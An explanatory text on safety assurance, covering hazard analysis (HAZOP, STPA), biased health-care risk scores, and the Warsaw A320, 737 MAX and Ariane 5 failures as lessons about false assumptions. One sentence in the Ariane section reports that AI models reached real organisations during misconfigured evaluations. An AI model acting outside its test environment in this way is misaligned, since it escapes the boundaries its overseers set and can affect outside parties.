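"Late" adds nothing here, but the entry is worth keeping because it shows that somebody considered the case. Even guidewords that seem absurd at first can describe possible faults. "Reverse" would mean a buzzer that sounds while the heart beats and falls silent when the heart stops, which could happen if someone connected a switch the wrong way round.

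The team then applies the same words to the inputs. "More", applied to the heartbeat, suggests a heart that beats too fast, which the ward in the earlier example wanted to know about but nobody mentioned. The guidewords only prompt the question, so the team has to know enough medicine to see why the answer matters. Because a HAZOP examines items one at a time, it is less suited to finding harm that arises when every item does what its designers intended.

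### Tracing losses back through a system of control

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call accidents of this kind system failures. They think such failures often result from drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly, around the mechanism and the people who handle it, and overlooking the organisation around them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, partly to find these wider causes. It works backwards from harms in four steps, which the heart monitor can illustrate:

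1. The team lists the *losses* that people want to prevent, such as a patient dying for lack of help. It then lists the *hazards*, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to a loss under bad conditions. One is that a patient's heart has stopped and no nurse knows.
2. The team draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. The monitor alerts the nurse, the nurse treats the patient and can silence the monitor, and a manager sets the rota after reading a monthly count of alerts.
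3. For each control action, the team asks whether a hazard could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it, takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. This produces a list of *unsafe control actions*. For example, the nurse silences the buzzer while the patient's heart is still stopped, or the manager cuts the night staff because there have been few alerts.
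4. The team works out how each unsafe action could come about. The nurse may have answered three false alerts in the past hour. The manager may not know that nurses were finding most patients in trouble before the buzzer sounded.

In the manager's case no component has failed, and a HAZOP on the buzzer would probably not cover the rota. The results also have the right form for requirements. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) points out that such results express a need for better control without specifying how to achieve it. The hospital could meet that need by changing the monthly report, the rota rules or the monitor.

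STPA takes a lot of expert time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive and used mainly for systems such as aircraft, where people could die. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts the method for people who build machine-learning systems and reports trials with graduate students and at workshops. Such trials can show that newcomers can follow the method, but not how many hazards they would miss.

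### A score for patients who take opioids

Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues had already tried STPA on a machine-learning system in *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022). US states' prescription drug monitoring programmes track prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. The system uses these records to give each patient a risk score, which doctors and pharmacists consult before they prescribe or dispense. The researchers confirmed that 27 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia relied on such a score.

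Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert did the work in two weeks. They had no access to a real score or its data, so they analysed a notional system pieced together from user manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal requirements and published research. They listed about 30 losses and sorted them into five groups: death, injury or disability; unequal benefits or harms; social or economic injury; worse health care; and pushing patients into crime or unsafe treatment. From these they derived 10 hazards, including overprescribing, underprescribing and doctors abandoning patients. They drew seven control loops and analysed two, one for patient care and one for the developers' decisions about data, and found 13 unsafe control actions. In one of these actions, the software shows zero when it has no score for a patient, so a doctor may prescribe opioids freely to somebody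 prone to addiction.

They had to adapt parts of the method. Asking whether an action came too early or too late made little sense for a choice of training data, so they asked whether there was too much or too little of something. They also noticed that doctors can react to being controlled. The programme tracks how much each doctor prescribes, and a doctor who wants to look better on that measure can drop patients with high scores. To find such behaviour, they suggest analysing control relationships in both directions.

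In the first step, the researchers wrote down what the system was for. Its supporters wanted to save lives in the opioid epidemic, but the researchers concluded that the developers had built the score to minimise drug diversion (the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs). Reducing diversion achieves the supporters' aim only if it also reduces deaths. The researchers argued that it could instead increase them, because a patient whose doctor refuses treatment may turn to more dangerous illegal drugs. They noted that overdose deaths had risen while diversion and prescribing fell, but claimed only that these figures didn't refute their argument.

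Later evidence weakens this finding, at least for NarxCare, the most widely used of these scores. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, report that the vendor published technical documentation in 2023. According to that documentation, the vendor trained the model to distinguish more than 5,000 people who had died of unintentional overdoses from 500,000 patients who had received controlled drugs and had not died this way. Predicting overdose deaths is much closer to the goal of saving lives than predicting diversion is. Wrongly high scores and abandoned patients remain hazards whatever the developers trained the model to predict.

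It is hard to tell from the study how much STPA contributed. Bloomfield and Rushby credit this line of work with finding previously unrecognised hazards, but the 2022 paper presents a case where people had already identified social and ethical risks, so it mainly tests whether the method recovers known harms. No second team tried to do the same without STPA. The researchers say in the 2023 paper that results depend on the participating experts much more than in a conventional safety analysis, and that including a sociologist helped. When an assurance case includes the claim that a team has found all the hazards, a reviewer should therefore ask who was on the team as well as which method it used.

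### The algorithm that predicted cost

A US health-care algorithm shows how a system can do what its developers asked and still fail the people it was for. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems buy software that gives each patient a risk score. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, where a score in the top 3 per cent automatically put a patient forward for the programme.

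The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

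This happened because the algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, and the health system treated the result as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally sick White patients. The cost predictions were sound and, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, equally accurate for both groups.

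Suppose the written requirement was to rank patients by the cost of their care over the coming year. The other three claims could then all have been true. The assumptions might be that insurance records show what insurers paid, and that next year's costs will relate to this year's records as they did in the past. A specification that called for accurate cost predictions from those records would satisfy the requirement, and testing the program against actual costs would show that it worked for both Black and White patients. Only comparing the scores with the patients' illnesses could reveal the fault, and nothing in the documents would have required a tester to do that.

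If the written requirement was instead to find the patients most in need, the fault lies in the developers' false assumption that cost tracks need. So the same mistake can violate either of the first two claims, depending on what people wrote down. It would have been easier to catch as an assumption, because anyone with the medical records could have tested it. Asking "why cost?" during elicitation might have revealed that assumption. Jatho and colleagues suggest that STPA could have prompted an early check for racial disparities, which is plausible but easy to say in hindsight.

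All this describes the product in 2019. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. But the vendor repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost. This version reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health-care providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

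*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for choosing what a model should predict. It compares possible targets, such as total cost and number of chronic conditions, before anyone builds the full system. In a test on health-care costs, a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that when a model predicts a stand-in for what people care about, giving it more information about each patient can make its rankings worse.

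### How often faults begin in the requirements

A single case can't show how common such faults are, and the counts that exist seldom separate the four claims. In one of the best-known counts, published in 1993, Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist who worked with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, analyzed 387 software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She counted an error as safety-related if the project's records rated its possible effects as significant or catastrophic. These safety-related errors arose most often from discrepancies between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed to work properly, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system.

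People often cite this study as evidence that most dangerous faults begin in the requirements. That is fair if "requirements" has its everyday engineering sense, which includes much of what Rushby would call specifications and assumptions. For example, engineers who misunderstood what signal a valve sends made a false assumption, but they may still have known what NASA wanted.

The stage at which engineers collect the errors also affects the figures. By the time of system testing, earlier tests have removed many simple coding mistakes, so requirements account for a larger share of the errors than they would over the whole project. But a tester can only record a discrepancy with something she expects. A wish that nobody expressed rarely appears in test records, so these counts may understate how often the requirements miss the customer's intent. Lutz's figures support putting effort into requirements,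 but they don't measure how often the first claim fails.

### Whose intent counts

A sceptic may object that "the customer's intent" doesn't refer to anything definite. Customers disagree among themselves, they change their minds, and some want things that harm other people.

Disagreement is the easiest of these to deal with. On the ward, the nurses want few false alerts, the cardiologist wants no missed ones, and the finance director wants a cheap monitor. Somebody with authority has to decide between them, and the claim then becomes that the requirements match the institution's decision. The evidence should include who decided, what the others wanted and why they didn't get it. Nurses who still think the monitor is too sensitive may muffle the buzzer with a towel, so their objections belong in the hazard analysis even after they have been overruled.

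Customers change their minds, so the claim that the requirements match what they want holds only as of a certain date. Using a system also leads people to want new things. Van Lamsweerde advises engineers to think beyond the first version of the world-to-be, for example to what drivers will want once they are used to an automatic handbrake. The developers can plan to return to the ward some months after installation, taking the complaints as well as the failure log.

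The third part of the objection is more serious. In the cost case, *Introducing the Team Card* (2025) traces the disparity to whether people defined the problem as reducing spending or widening access to care. If a health system wanted to identify expensive patients so that it could spend less, the requirement to predict cost matched its intent. The first claim would then be true even though sick patients went without help.

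Critical requirements are a partial answer. Rushby writes that society, as well as the customer, expects assurance that a system won't cause unintended harm, and that regulators, insurers and others generally set the threshold for acceptable risk. So critical requirements don't come only from the customer. The owner of an office block can't order a lift whose doors could crush people, even if she accepts the risk to her tenants.

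But this reply works only if somebody names the harm and somebody other than the customer has the power to insist on preventing it. Neither is certain for the opioid scores. The law review article *Dosing Discrimination* says the monitoring platforms were designed for law enforcement agencies, which also paid for them. A score that made doctors wary of anyone who might be selling pills could match those agencies' intent well while patients in severe pain went untreated. The 2022 STPA study includes untreated pain because the researchers chose patients as the main stakeholders. They also mention that a system's owners or operators typically define the losses. A team that started from the police's concerns could have followed the same four steps and ended with a different list. As for outside pressure, Wang and colleagues report that NarxCare reached clinics without the review that US regulators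 require before a medical device goes on sale.

Rushby's word "unintended" points to another limit. Suppose a man orders an app that secretly reports where his wife is. Its requirements may match his intent exactly, and he may even add a critical requirement that nobody else can see the data. "Don't violate my privacy" would protect him but not her. The harm is the purpose of the system, so asking the customer what he wants, however carefully, will not produce a requirement that protects her. Somebody else has to supply it or refuse to build the app.

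## Showing that the assumptions match the world

Assumptions about the world, unlike the customer's intent, can be tested directly. When a false one goes unnoticed, it is often because people tested it under easier conditions than the real ones, or reused it somewhere it was no longer true.

### Kinds of assumption and the evidence for each

Most assumptions are about physical behaviour, component failures, other systems, the people who operate the machine, or the pattern of use. Each kind needs different evidence, and that evidence can mislead in different ways. The figures in this table are illustrative, like the earlier heart monitor figures.

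| Kind | Example | Main evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical behaviour | When a heart stops, the sound from the chest drops below the threshold within 2 seconds | Measurements on patients | All the patients were lying still |
| Component failures | The microphone fails at most once in ten years | The supplier's tests and records of returned units | The ward wipes it daily with a fluid the supplier never tried |
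| Other systems | Emergency power starts within 15 seconds of a power cut | The other system's documents and a joint test | Somebody replaces the generator afterwards |
| Operators | A nurse notices the buzzer within 10 seconds | Timed trials with nurses at work | The nurses know that a trial is under way |
| Pattern of use | Each nurse looks after at most eight monitored patients | Rotas and field records from similar wards | The ward takes extra patients in winter |

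Supplier data need particular care because, as Rushby warns, the documents for components and neighbouring systems are often incomplete, especially about failure modes. A data sheet may give the microphone's failure rate but not whether a failed microphone goes silent or hums. This matters because the monitor would treat silence as a stopped heart and a hum as a healthy one.

It takes many trials to show that an event is rare. Suppose the hospital runs 60 timed trials and a nurse notices the buzzer within 10 seconds in every one. If nurses missed that limit 5 per cent of the time, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or a little under 5 per cent. The trials are therefore good evidence that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent. Equally good evidence that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a miss. Either result would apply only to conditions like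 those of the trials.

### What to do with each assumption

An engineer can take every assumption through the same four steps:

1. *Write it down* in a form that could turn out to be false. "Nurses respond quickly" is too vague to test. "A nurse notices the buzzer within 10 seconds, at any hour, with the ward's other alarms in use" can be tested.
2. *Name its source* and the date. A guess by the day sister and a month of timed trials may produce the same number, and a reviewer needs to know which one she is looking at.
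3. *Ask which requirement fails if it is false*, and how wrong it would have to be. In the earlier example the slowest alert took 18 seconds against a limit of 20, so the nurse could take up to 12 seconds before the requirement failed. If no requirement depends on an assumption, the team can delete it.
4. *Test it, design it away or monitor it in operation.* The more harm would follow from a false assumption, the stronger the case for doing more than one of these.

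Designing an assumption away usually means replacing it with another. If the hospital gives the nurses pagers, the monitor no longer depends on their being within earshot, but it now depends on their carrying charged pagers and on the signal reaching the linen store. The change is worthwhile if the new assumption is easier to make true or to check. Somebody should also check the whole list for contradictions, because anything can be proved from assumptions that contradict one another.

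The first step is harder than it looks. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) surveys 75 papers on how developers use knowledge of the field a system works in. According to the survey, this knowledge is often tacit, held in experts' heads and an organisation's habits, and acquiring it and writing it down precisely are recurring problems. But writing an assumption down is not enough, as three well-documented accidents illustrate.

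### Warsaw, 1993: when is an aircraft on the ground?

An Airbus A320 slows down after landing with wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines, and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that rise to reduce lift. Spoilers and reversers that deployed fully in flight could cause a crash, so the aircraft must not deploy them until it has landed. Its computers cannot observe directly that it has landed, so they have to infer it from sensors.

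The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions for the spoilers and reversers to deploy. Once the crew had selected the spoilers, they would extend if both main landing gear legs were compressed or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if both legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The crew could not override either rule, even in an emergency.

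On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 approached Warsaw in heavy rain. Other crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual allowed. The tower had reported a wind from the right, and the pilot banked to the right to counter it. By the time he landed, the wind had an 18-knot component from behind. The right wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The aircraft was still fast enough for its wings to carry much of its weight, and the left leg did not register a landing until 9 seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the wheel brakes took effect about 4 seconds later. The report is inconsistent about the reason for the brakes' delay, with one passage tying them to a wheel speed of 72 knots and another to a reference speed calculated by the brake computer.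 The aircraft ran off the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The false assumption was roughly that a landed aircraft either puts a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each main landing-gear leg or turns the wheels on both legs faster than 72 knots. Neither condition held for nine seconds.

The implementation seems to have met its specification. Kelly's lecture slides, *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, sum up the accident as "Everything functioned as designed". He also calls the requirement not to deploy these devices in the air a good idea, and airlines would presumably agree. But he uses the accident to illustrate how the intent of a requirement can get lost as engineers break it down into detailed ones. In Rushby's scheme, that means the specification failed to satisfy the requirements.

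Either classification is defensible, depending on what the developers had written down. If the documents stated the assumption about loads and wheel speeds, the specification followed from it and the assumption was false. If they didn't, nothing in the documents connected a compressed leg with being on the ground, and the specification never satisfied the requirement that the aircraft be able to brake once it had landed. Any false assumption that nobody has recorded likewise first appears as a gap in the argument from specification to requirement.

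The commission gave the cause as the crew's incorrect decisions and actions, and treated the design of the braking systems as a limit on what they could do. The crew landed with more tailwind than the 10 knots their manual allowed, although they could still have climbed away and tried again. But the aircraft covered 755 metres during the nine-second delay, and the commission calculated that it needed only about 310 metres more runway than it had. Earlier braking might therefore have prevented the accident despite the crew's mistakes, though the water on the runway makes this uncertain. The commission recommended that Airbus study a way for crews to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency whatever the sensors indicated.

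### The 737 MAX: how will the pilots respond?

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and in some conditions these engines tended to push the plane's nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again 5 seconds after they released the switches.

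The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reviews how Boeing judged the danger of MCAS acting when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unintended movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, that doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength, that they would act immediately to relieve the forces on the control column, and that they would follow the procedure they had memorised. On this basis Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

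The grade determined how reliable everything else had to be. According to Rushby's account of the US rules, the guideline for a "major" failure is a probability of about one in 100,000 per flight hour. For a catastrophic failure it is about one in a billion, and no single fault may be allowed to cause one. A faulty reading from one sensor could trigger MCAS. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not regain control, that design would have been very hard to defend.

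Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it moved the simulated stabilizer directly, without reproducing any of the faults that could trigger MCAS. In both accidents, a false reading from a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The same reading also shook the captain's control column, a warning that the aircraft is about to lose lift, and made the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides disagree. The accident pilots therefore had to recognise several problems at once, instead of the single problem in the simulator, with no indication of which to deal with first.

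The NTSB judged that none of the crews on three flights with unwanted stabilizer movements responded as Boeing had assumed. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the stabilizer moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered each movement until the last few. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the crew apparently did cut off power to the stabilizer's motor, which is part of the memorised procedure. Level flight still required a constant pull on the controls, and the flight recorder showed the motor working again half a minute before the crash. The two accidents killed 346 people. Another crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same fault, and landed safely after several unwanted movements and three checklists.

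The NTSB's account does not suggest that the program departed from its specification, and the specification met the safety requirement if pilots behaved as assumed. On that reading, the fault lies in the assumptions. Indonesia's investigators agreed in part. They found that the assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect" (The Jakarta Post, *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash*, 2019). They also blamed the lack of guidance about MCAS in manuals and training, and their final report lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). The NTSB stressed that its own report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

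Bloomfield and Rushby list MCAS among system failures, which can also begin with a faulty part. One could also fault the specification for relying on one sensor at a time, and the two descriptions are compatible. For MCAS, the sensor and the pilots were both part of the world, and the assumption about the pilots was the safeguard for when the sensor was wrong. The easiest remedy for a false assumption may be to change the specification so that it no longer needs the assumption.

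Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models. FAA guidance permitted them, which gave Boeing reason to expect approval but did not show how pilots would actually respond. The NTSB noted that a joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop tools for checking such assumptions and then revise its guidance to require their use.

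### Ariane 5: whose trajectory?

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and motion. The rocket carried two identical units, one as a backup, and their software was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

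Part of that software aligned the unit before launch and then continued to run for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if somebody halted the countdown in its last seconds. It had no use on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. It calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might grow too large to convert. They protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

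That reasoning was right about the velocity value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value overflowed. The overflow shut down the backup unit and, about 0.05 seconds later, the active unit, which was running the same program. The active unit then sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

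The implementation met its specification in one respect, which was that the unit had to report any such error and then shut down. The Board accepted that the supplier had only followed the specification, but it classified the cause as "specification and design errors" in the unit's software, not as a false assumption. Arguably, three of the four claims failed. Two assumptions were false, namely that horizontal velocity would stay within Ariane 4's range and that an error of this kind must come from a random hardware failure, which the backup would survive. The specification required a shutdown in flight, after which the unit could not restart. The requirement for a quick restart of the countdown no longer matched anything the customer wanted.

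The velocity assumption still seems the most useful thing to blame, because it would have been easy to check. The project had Ariane 5's trajectory, and engineers used it in many simulations of complete flights. But the partners had agreed not to include it in the unit's specification, so no one tested the unit against it. The Board found no reference in the source code to any justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, and thought the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

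Tests also depend on assumptions. In 1992 the project decided to use software models of the two units in its flight simulations, partly because it considered the real units already fully qualified. The Board concluded that including the real units could have revealed the fault. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, so the assumption that the test environment was cut off from the outside world was false.

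### Operational design domains

Developers can reduce what they have to assume by limiting where the system may work. An *operational design domain* is a written statement of the conditions under which an automated system is meant to work. The term is most common for self-driving vehicles. For a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus, the domain might be the campus roads, in daylight, without snow, at up to 25 kilometres an hour. Each condition is an assumption, and the assurance case covers the shuttle only while all of them hold.

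Something has to keep the shuttle inside its domain. The shuttle might detect snow and stop, or a dispatcher might cancel the service. Either way, the developers have replaced the assumption "it isn't snowing" with "the shuttle, or the dispatcher, detects snow in time", which needs its own evidence. They also have to decide what the shuttle should do if snow starts while it is halfway across a junction. A condition such as "normal traffic" is of little use, because neither the shuttle nor the dispatcher could reliably tell when it no longer held.

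The 10-knot limit on tailwind at Warsaw was a condition of this kind. It was in the manual, and the cockpit instruments displayed the wind, but the crew did not react to the display and the tower's wind data were out of date. The tailwind exceeded the limit, and nothing stopped the aircraft from landing.

Components also need domains. The Ariane board noted that the specification of the inertial reference system did not mention the restrictions that followed from the system's design. It argued that declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that doing so would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. If the specification had stated a limit on horizontal velocity, engineers could have checked the reused unit simply by comparing that limit with the velocity expected on Ariane 5.

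A narrow domain is easier to justify than a wide one, so some engineers propose very narrow domains for components that have to recognise what is around them. A narrow domain also makes the system less useful, and the operator will feel pressure to widen it; a hospital that has paid for a shuttle, for example, will want to run it after dark.

### Change after deployment

Evidence for an assumption can go out of date as the world changes. Parts wear out. Three of the four main tyres on the aircraft at Warsaw were considerably worn, which made it easier for them to slide on the water. A supplier may replace one microphone with another, or a ward may fit heavier doors that muffle a buzzer so that nobody hears it. The machine itself can change people's habits. A successful system may also be used in places its developers never considered, which is in effect what happened to Ariane 4's software.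 In their survey, Araújo and colleagues list maintaining such knowledge over the long term as a recurring problem.

It helps to give each assumption a trigger, an event after which somebody must check it again. For the nurses' response time, the triggers might be a new rota, a change to the building, or another device that beeps. A yearly review is also useful, but if new doors were installed a week after it, their effect could go unchecked for almost a year.

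Developers can also put a system into use gradually. In Rushby's example of a new type of airliner, the evidence at first has to support confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in, say, the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. When a fault does appear, the regulator can order a correction or ground the fleet, as the FAA did in January 2013 over the Boeing 787's batteries. The method relies on the next period being like the last one. Ariane 4's flights without this failure were no evidence about Ariane 5's faster trajectory.

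Checking assumptions also depends on reports of trouble reaching someone who can act on them. After the Lion Air aircraft's next-to-last flight, the captain told an engineer about the warnings he had seen. But according to Indonesia's investigators, as The Jakarta Post reported, an indicator that should have revealed the error had not been developed correctly, so the crew could not document the error in a way that would have led maintenance staff to the miscalibrated sensor. The aircraft took off again, even though the flight had produced evidence that could have prevented the accident.

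### What a monitor can and cannot detect

The machine can check some assumptions continuously. A runtime monitor is a program that compares what the system observes with what the developers assumed, and responds if the two differ. It can use only shared phenomena, so developers may have to create one. If they add a button beside each bed for the nurse to press on arrival, the heart monitor can record every response time, and the hospital will learn within weeks if the night shift is slow.

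Comparing sources can reveal that one of them is wrong. On the two MAX aircraft that crashed, the left sensor read higher than the right, by about 20 degrees on one aircraft and 59 on the other. Software that compared the sensors could not have determined which was wrong, but the disagreement alone would have been a good reason not to push the nose down. At Warsaw, the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read between 0 and 2 feet throughout the nine seconds when the left leg registered no landing.

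Comparing two sources fails when the same cause affects both. Ariane's backup gave no protection because it ran the same software at the same velocity. A monitor is also little use when harm is the first observable sign of a false assumption, or when the assumption is about something far from any sensor, such as whether the pharmacy stocks the drug a nurse will need.

Once a system detects a broken assumption, it has to respond, and the response rests on assumptions too. Ariane's units detected the overflow and shut down, which destroyed the rocket. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead. If the response is to warn a person, each new alarm adds to the load on someone who may already be dealing with several. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not accounted for this effect in its assumptions. A monitor that adds a warning can therefore undermine an assumption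 about the people meant to heed it.

### Assumptions that nobody has thought of

The procedure, the domain and the monitor deal only with assumptions that somebody has listed, and the dangerous ones may be those that nobody has listed. No team can show that its list is complete. Kelly likewise thinks that nobody could prove safety requirements complete, even with unlimited money.

The objection is correct, but it explains fewer of the accidents than one might expect. Boeing had written down its assumptions about pilots. Ariane's engineers had discussed the velocity value and agreed to leave it unprotected. The designers of the landing logic at Warsaw had in effect written down their beliefs about landings when they set its thresholds. These teams could have tested their assumptions against a cockpit full of warnings, a different trajectory and a gusty landing, respectively. Accident reports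 may exaggerate how often the assumptions were already on paper, since investigators find it easier to recognise an assumption once it has failed. Still, a team with limited time would probably do better to test its listed assumptions under harsher conditions than to spend all of it searching for new ones.

Reviewers can also extend the list of assumptions systematically, by asking why each step from the specification to a requirement follows. This will turn up assumptions that no one had stated. The Ariane board recommended a similar search through the code, in which reviewers would identify every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies and check each against the limits on the equipment's use.

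Designers can reduce the damage from the remaining assumptions without knowing which one will fail. For example, the Board recommended running only the software that the flight needs, and confining an error to the task in which it occurs. Either measure could have saved the rocket, even if nobody had thought about horizontal velocity. The Warsaw commission proposed an emergency override, which would likewise help in landings that no one has imagined. But an override would also let a crew deploy the reversers in the air by mistake, so the designers would have to assume that a frightened crew would use it only on the ground.

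## Showing that the specification meets the requirements, given the assumptions

Even if every assumption about the world is true, a machine built to its specification may not have the effect the customer wants. To show that it will, somebody has to connect the documents by reasoning. With W for the assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements, the condition to establish is

W ∧ S ⇒ R

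The sign ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". In words, whenever the world behaves as assumed and the machine behaves as specified, the requirements hold. Jackson and Zave stated the same condition for their turnstile, using E for the environment. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler call it the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in their lecture slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023).

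### A proof for the heart monitor

In the earlier example, four delays added up to 18 seconds, within the 20-second limit. The addition becomes a proof once we state what each step relies on. Suppose a patient's heart stops at time 0.

1. By second 2, the sound from his chest has dropped below the threshold, and it stays there. This is the assumption about chest sounds.
2. By second 7, the sound has been below the threshold for 5 seconds without a break. This follows from step 1, but only because the assumption includes the words "and stays there".
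3. By second 8, the buzzer has started, and it keeps sounding. This is the specification.
4. By second 18, a nurse has noticed the buzzer. This is the assumption about nurses. It needs the buzzer to keep sounding, because a nurse who would notice after nine seconds can't notice a buzzer that stopped after three.
5. So an alert has reached a nurse within 20 seconds. This relies on a decision about words, namely that noticing the buzzer counts as the alert reaching her.

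The proof is more useful for checking the wording of the assumptions and the requirement than for its arithmetic. If we shortened the assumption to "the sound drops below the threshold within 2 seconds", step 2 would fail, because a stray noise every four seconds could keep restarting the count and the buzzer might never start. Step 5 depends on a decision about what the ward meant. If it meant that a nurse should be at the bedside, the proof needs another assumption, about how long she takes to walk there, and only 2 seconds remain for the walk.

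The proof also treats the assumptions as always true. If the sound fails to drop in time for 1 patient in 100, and nurses miss their limit 5 times in 100, we can conclude only that at least 94 per cent of alerts arrive in time, because the two kinds of miss might never coincide. Van Lamsweerde warns that arguments get much more complicated when a requirement has to hold in some percentage of cases, and when he wrote, he knew of little support for such arguments.

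When a proof fails, Godfrey and colleagues list three possible causes: the requirements may be unreasonable, the system may not do enough, or the developers may not be assuming enough about the environment. For example, the variant of the monitor that waited 10 seconds took 23 seconds in the slowest case, which exceeded the ward's limit. The ward could relax its limit, the developers could shorten the wait, or somebody could change the assumption about nurses from 10 seconds to 7. Changing the assumption takes almost no work, so a reviewer should carefully check any assumption that somebody added or tightened to make a proof work.

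In the slides' example, the traffic lights at a junction never show green in two crossing directions at once. To conclude from this that crossing traffic won't collide, one must assume that drivers obey the law and cars function correctly. The lecturers then ask how to make this assumption unnecessary. Their answers are steel walls that pop up on red and traffic lights that control the cars by radio, both of which still need power.

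### How the condition can hold for no good reason

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so if W and S can't both be true, W ∧ S ⇒ R holds whatever R is.

This can happen when the assumptions contradict one another. Suppose the monitor's list includes "at least one nurse is on the ward at all times", from the day sister, and "the ward is unstaffed from 3.00 to 3.15 during the shift change", from the rota. These cannot both be true, so anything follows from the list, including that a monitor with no buzzer alerts a nurse within 20 seconds. The contradiction could easily go unnoticed if the two statements were forty lines apart in a list that several people compiled.

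The specification can also conflict with the assumptions about the world. Suppose the specification is that a buzzer sounds at 120 decibels when a patient's heart stops, but one assumption is that the ward's power supply can't drive a buzzer above 90. The two are consistent as long as no heart stops. When one does, nothing that could happen would satisfy both, so the requirement follows trivially, even though the buzzer on the ward would be too quiet.

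Van Lamsweerde deals with this by requiring the specification, assumptions and domain properties to be consistent with each other before he accepts that they establish a requirement. The 2000 reference model by Gunter, Gunter, Jackson and Zave requires more than consistency, because the quiet buzzer's documents are consistent on any night when nobody's heart stops.

### The six formulas of the reference model

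P and M are again the program and its platform. In the table, v stands for everything in the environment the system can detect, h for everything in the environment that is hidden from it, and s for everything the system controls. ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". Formulas 1 and 4 apply to every h, v and s. The notation is slightly simpler than the paper's.

| | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
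| 1 | W ∧ M ∧ P ⇒ R | If the program runs on its platform in a world that behaves as assumed, the requirements hold. |
| 2 | ∃h,v,s: W | At least one course of events fits all the assumptions. |
| 3 | ∀v: (∃h,s: W) ⇒ (∃h,s: W ∧ M ∧ P) | Whatever the system may detect, if the assumptions allow it, the program can run in that situation without contradicting them. |
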